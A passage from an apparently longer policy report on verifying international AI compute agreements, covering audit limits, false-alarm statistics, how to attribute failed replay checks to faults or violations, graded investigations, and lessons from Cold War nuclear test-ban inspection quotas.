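These estimates cover only information leaving through the monitored links. The gateway sets no comparable limit on what enters, because customers can write whatever they like. Limiting outgoing data also does not rule out hidden work whose useful result is only a few words long. Cankaya and colleagues therefore say the gateway needs to be combined with checks on how the hardware was used.

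### What no audit of the facility can cover

The audit does not cover undeclared data centres, which have no taps. It also misses accelerators that the prover has moved out of a monitored building, unless inspectors notice that they are missing. Regular checks of serial numbers would help. A memory wipe could also serve as a rough stock check, because absent servers cannot return their share of the data, but it would show only that memory was present, not that an accelerator was.

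Some results of hidden work never need to leave the site. A hidden model could write training text for a declared run there, or hidden experiments could inform the declared run's design. In both cases, the declared run's records would be accurate.

People may be better placed than instruments to reveal unrecorded activity, since a large project needs staff who know about it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, each of which can provide evidence of both hidden work and hidden sites. They consider the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

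The table sets out what a verifier would need for four claims that a prover might make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | State of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The declared model produced the recorded answers | Committed traffic, random openings, and replay or a zero-knowledge proof | Researchers have tested replay and proofs separately, but not on records from a tap in a commercial service |
| The cluster did no training | Limited bandwidth between groups of accelerators, current monitoring, and memory wipes or backend samples to cover training inside a group | Prototypes exist for bandwidth limits (four accelerators) and current monitoring (one); memory wiping is at the stage of first experiments, and backend sampling is untested |
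| The cluster ran no other workload | Verified work that adds up to nearly all of the capacity, a sealed physical perimeter, and a limit on unexplained output | No published test of resource accounting; even a gap of a few per cent could hide a large job |
| The prover has no hidden site | Chip registries, inspections, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers | Many of these methods have precedents, but their reliability for AI is unknown; records from declared sites cannot support the claim |

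## Responding to a failed check

An audit that opens 3,000 records a day will sometimes fail even if nobody is cheating. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* distinguishes three kinds of failure but does not explain how to investigate them. It describes that as partly a political question.

| What happened | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations |
|---|---|---|
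| The record is missing or does not match its hash | A failed disk, or a bug in the software that rebuilds the packets | The prover deleted or altered the record |
| The replay gives a different output | A mistake in the manifest, a faulty chip, or a bug in the replay software | Another model or computation produced the record |
| The auditing clusters disagree | A fault in one cluster | One side made its cluster fail, to block a verdict or leak a bit |

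A missing or altered record counts against the prover outright. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover can check each hash as the tap sends it and should object then if the hash is wrong, so it could hardly blame the tap months later.

A replay that gives a different output is harder to interpret. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their replay test flags bugs as well as attacks. This helps a company monitoring its own servers, but under a treaty it means that either a software bug or a violation can cause a failed check.

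Faulty chips probably explain few of these alarms. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found at most one error per billion device-hours and another that found at most 30. The estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for silent faults in a training run works out at 10,000 to 100,000 per billion hours. These figures measure different kinds of fault, but the gap is still very large. A year's sample represents only about 310 accelerator-hours of the original work, so even at the highest rate, faults would spoil about one sampled answer every 30 years, or two per year if each fault spoiled a whole batch of 64. Frequent alarms would therefore suggest bad software, bad record-keeping or cheating.

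When the clusters disagree, the record remains unjudged, and the parties must not count it as a pass. It would help to know which cluster reported what, but the parties would have to agree beforehand to release the separate verdicts in such cases. Nearly all of an honest prover's records are true, so a random fault in the prover's cluster would usually make it report a mismatch that the others did not find. A match from the prover's cluster when both others report a mismatch is much more suspicious.

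With zero-knowledge proofs, the prover might also fail to deliver a proof because its machines were down or because rounding errors made the proof impossible. Song separates these cases with a public log of outages. Each declared outage must apply equally to all customers in a declared part of the service, so a provider cannot invent one just to avoid proving a single request.

### How many false alarms to expect

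If the check wrongly fails one honest record in 10,000, the yearly number of false alarms is

$$3{,}000\times365\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\approx110.$$

The rate has to apply to whole records, because the same rate per token would produce far more alarms.

The probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how common violations are. If one record in a million is false, a year of openings should find about one, so only roughly one alarm in 111 would be genuine. If one record in 1,000 is false, the audit should produce about 1,100 genuine alarms per year, ten times the number of false ones. Large-scale cheating would therefore be obvious from the total number of alarms.

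The parties can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for raising an alarm or by requiring a record to fail a second test as well. The table uses illustrative numbers. It assumes that the first test gives each record a score, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that false records score five standard deviations higher than honest ones on average. It also assumes that the second test wrongly fails one honest record in 100 and detects 90 per cent of false ones.

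| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per year | False records recognised | Openings for a 95% chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 90% | 3,330 |
| Stricter threshold, 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 77% | 3,900 |
| Stricter still, 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 60% | 5,000 |
| First test at 1 in 10,000, and second test also fails | 1.1 | 81% | 3,700 |

The second test is the better choice here because it removes as many false alarms as the strictest threshold but misses half as many violations. The extra openings make up for missed violations only if the prover cheats repeatedly. If only one record matters, the strictest threshold will still miss it four times in ten, even when the sample contains it.

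The last row also assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Running the same replay again doesn't meet that assumption, because if the manifest names the wrong software version, every repeat will fail in the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest occasionally redoing computations that show large discrepancies, which deals with random hardware errors but not with a wrong manifest. A more independent test might compare the model's saved internal numbers, though a wrong manifest entry could spoil that too.

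Such mistakes also produce alarms in clusters. If one of the reference facility's 780 pods logged the wrong software version for a day, about four of that day's 3,000 openings would come from that pod, and all four might fail. Investigators should therefore look for what the failed records have in common before treating each as a separate case.

### Fault or violation

*A system overview* calls the difficulty of telling a fault from a violation the *attribution problem*. The threat of detection deters much less if the prover can plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but a verifier that treats every bug as a deliberate breach will make false accusations that soon end the agreement. The paper cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

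Suppose the parties know that faults cause 110 alarms in an average year and decide to ignore that many. Chance alone would make the yearly number vary by about 10 in either direction, so 131 alarms would not be very unusual. But a prover could also cause the 21 extra alarms by falsifying about 330,000 answers per day. Treating every alarm as a breach instead would mean accusing an honest state about twice a week.

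The parties therefore have to explain individual alarms instead of only counting them. *A system overview* calls for an agreed procedure that always attributes the alarm to either error or malice. This may not be achievable, because some evidence will have disappeared by the time anyone looks, for instance if the suspect server has since been repaired. The procedure therefore also needs a rule for cases that nobody can explain.

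To stop a prover from splitting one large violation into a series of small, doubtful ones, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, or a full penalty imposed with some probability. An honest prover would sometimes be penalised because of bad luck, so the penalty for a single unexplained alarm would have to be mild. Extra openings for the next few months might be enough.

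Investigators may also have to decide who is responsible. A customer could break the rules without the cloud company's knowledge, or a company could do so without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose reporting duties, since a cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own machines or territory sooner than an international verifier would. Reporting a violation directs suspicion at the party reported, and a company or government that stays silent may be complicit. Reporting would also help with honest mistakes, because the prover could replay some of its own records and correct manifest errors before the verifier draws a sample.

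### A graded investigation

Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from requesting clarification to shutting down clusters. The table combines these with the steps suited to a failed replay.

| Step | What it can settle | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the replay on other machines | Random faults in the auditing environment | One more verdict |
| Ask the prover to explain, and replay with a corrected manifest entry | Honest record-keeping errors | That a correction was necessary, and perhaps its type |
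| Open neighbouring records from the same pod and day | Whether the failure is isolated | More verdicts, linked to a particular place and time |
| Inspect the server and its error logs | Faulty chips and some kinds of tampering | Equipment, layout and fault history |
| Allow more detailed results, or let people read the files | What the computation was for | Possibly customer data, algorithms or code |
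| Pause some or all of the clusters | Whether a violation on them could be continuing | Little directly, but at a high economic cost |

The neighbouring records are a good test of the prover's explanation. If the prover says it logged the wrong software version for a day, the neighbours should also fail under the old entry and match under the corrected one. If it blames a single faulty calculation, the neighbours should match without any correction. Opening sixty neighbours would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record if 5 per cent of them were false. The parties should limit how many corrections the prover may try, particularly with tolerant replay, because the prover might eventually find one that makes a false record pass.

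Joint consultation can run alongside all these steps. Baker and colleagues draw on arms control studies that found permanent consultative commissions useful. In such a commission, experts from both sides deal with ambiguities promptly, before either government publicly accuses the other.

For the more intrusive steps, Baker and colleagues recommend that the first readers be the prover's own employees, who may already have access. The verifier's staff would read the prover's code only as a last resort, because doing so would break the promise of confidentiality.

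A pause can also vary in how many pods it covers. At the earlier figure of $100,000 in lost revenue per pod per day, stopping one pod is affordable, but stopping all 780 would cost $78 million per day. A pause also prevents the prover from finishing a forbidden run while the experts argue, but only on the declared clusters.

When the clusters disagree, the first step should be to examine the auditing equipment. If every disagreement gave the verifier more access to the prover's data, the verifier could make its own cluster fail on purpose to get that access. The prover has an incentive to delay each step, so every step needs a deadline.

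### Three inspections or seven

The parties would also have to agree on how many alarms may lead to an inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question in their test-ban talks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, scientists from East and West estimated in 1958 that 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year would look the same on a seismograph as a deep underground test of about five kilotons. On-site inspections were meant to resolve these false alarms.

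According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 they were again offering two or three, and the United States had lowered its figure to seven.

The two sides did not even agree on what should determine the number of inspections. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiator Fedorenko complains that the United States still tied it to the number of unidentified seismic events. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records that six days later the inspection procedures and the number and location of the seismic stations were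 also still unsettled.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a compromise in his *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. About 73 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He recommended a quota of 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union, which matched Khrushchev's three per year, and another ten for the Kuriles alone. The United States could have used up to four inspections from the first quota and three from the second in any one year, for a total of seven.

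Wiesner's idea could work for data centres if most false alarms come from clusters that do little sensitive work, such as those serving the public. The parties could allow many inspections at these clusters and few at those used for defence. A prover might then move its violations to the defence clusters, but this would cause more alarms there than the parties expected.

The quota also shows why a low false-alarm rate matters politically. With 110 unexplained alarms a year, seven inspections would cover only 6 per cent. If repeated replays, corrections and neighbouring records explained all but two or three of the alarms, even the two or three inspections that Khrushchev offered would be enough.

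### Better assurance and exposed secrets

Mark Daley stresses in War on the Rocks that three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismologists' figures. He expects AI agreements to involve the same kind of judgement, and opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that a deal is unverifiable. Opponents of the test ban did this with the possibility of muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but they emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat.

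He also explains why better monitoring can worsen the trade-off between assurance and secrecy. The analysis that exposes a violation can also extract secrets from apparently harmless data. A series of compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state has another reason to restrict access because better AI systems could later infer more from the stored data.

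Even if each entry in an alarm log gave only the time, the pod and the cause, several years of entries would show which hardware fails and when the software changes. The prover might reasonably want to keep the causes inside the facility and release only a notice that the parties had resolved the alarm.

Daley calls his partial answer *filterability*. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state. He also accepts that such safeguards cannot control what intelligence services infer from other sources.

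Agreeing on minimal disclosures in advance should work well for the early steps of an investigation. Repeating a replay or opening 60 neighbouring records does not have to reveal anything except verdicts, and an honest prover can predict nearly all of them. Advance agreement works less well for inspecting hardware or reading code, because investigators may not know beforehand what they need to see. If the early steps resolve nearly all alarms, the trade-off Daley describes applies to a few cases per year. Those cases could still end an agreement, because they look the most like cheating.

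### What trials would have to measure

Before deployment, the parties would need to know how often each kind of fault occurs. *A system overview* calls for tests to identify typical false alarms and their origins, but there are no such figures yet because nobody has built the complete system. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 checks of honest records without a false alarm, which would take ten days at 3,000 checks per day. To show that it is below 1 in a million, the trial needs about three million, which would take almost three years at that pace. The trial should also cover several software updates and hardware replacements, because mistakes are likely when something changes.

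The trials also need a team that tries to cheat. The team could hide false records among honest ones and prepare an innocent explanation for each. The organisers would measure how many of the false records the audit detects, and how often investigators mistake cheating for a fault or a fault for cheating. Catching all of 30 independent attempts would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that investigators would catch at least about 90 per cent of attempts of the same kind.

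Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on which threats to test, disclose who pays for the testing, and have independent teams repeat it. For sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust could publish the conclusions and their uncertainty without explaining how to evade the system.

Whether the audit can give a useful warning depends on how long it takes to resolve an alarm. At 110 alarms per year, about four investigations would be open at any time if each took two weeks, and about 27 if each took three months. The 25,000 unexplained accelerators in the earlier example could finish a run of $10^{25}$ operations in under 12 days, so a two-week investigation would end too late unless the parties had paused the suspect machines.

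Testing can start before there is a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley thinks AI verification cannot take that long and proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
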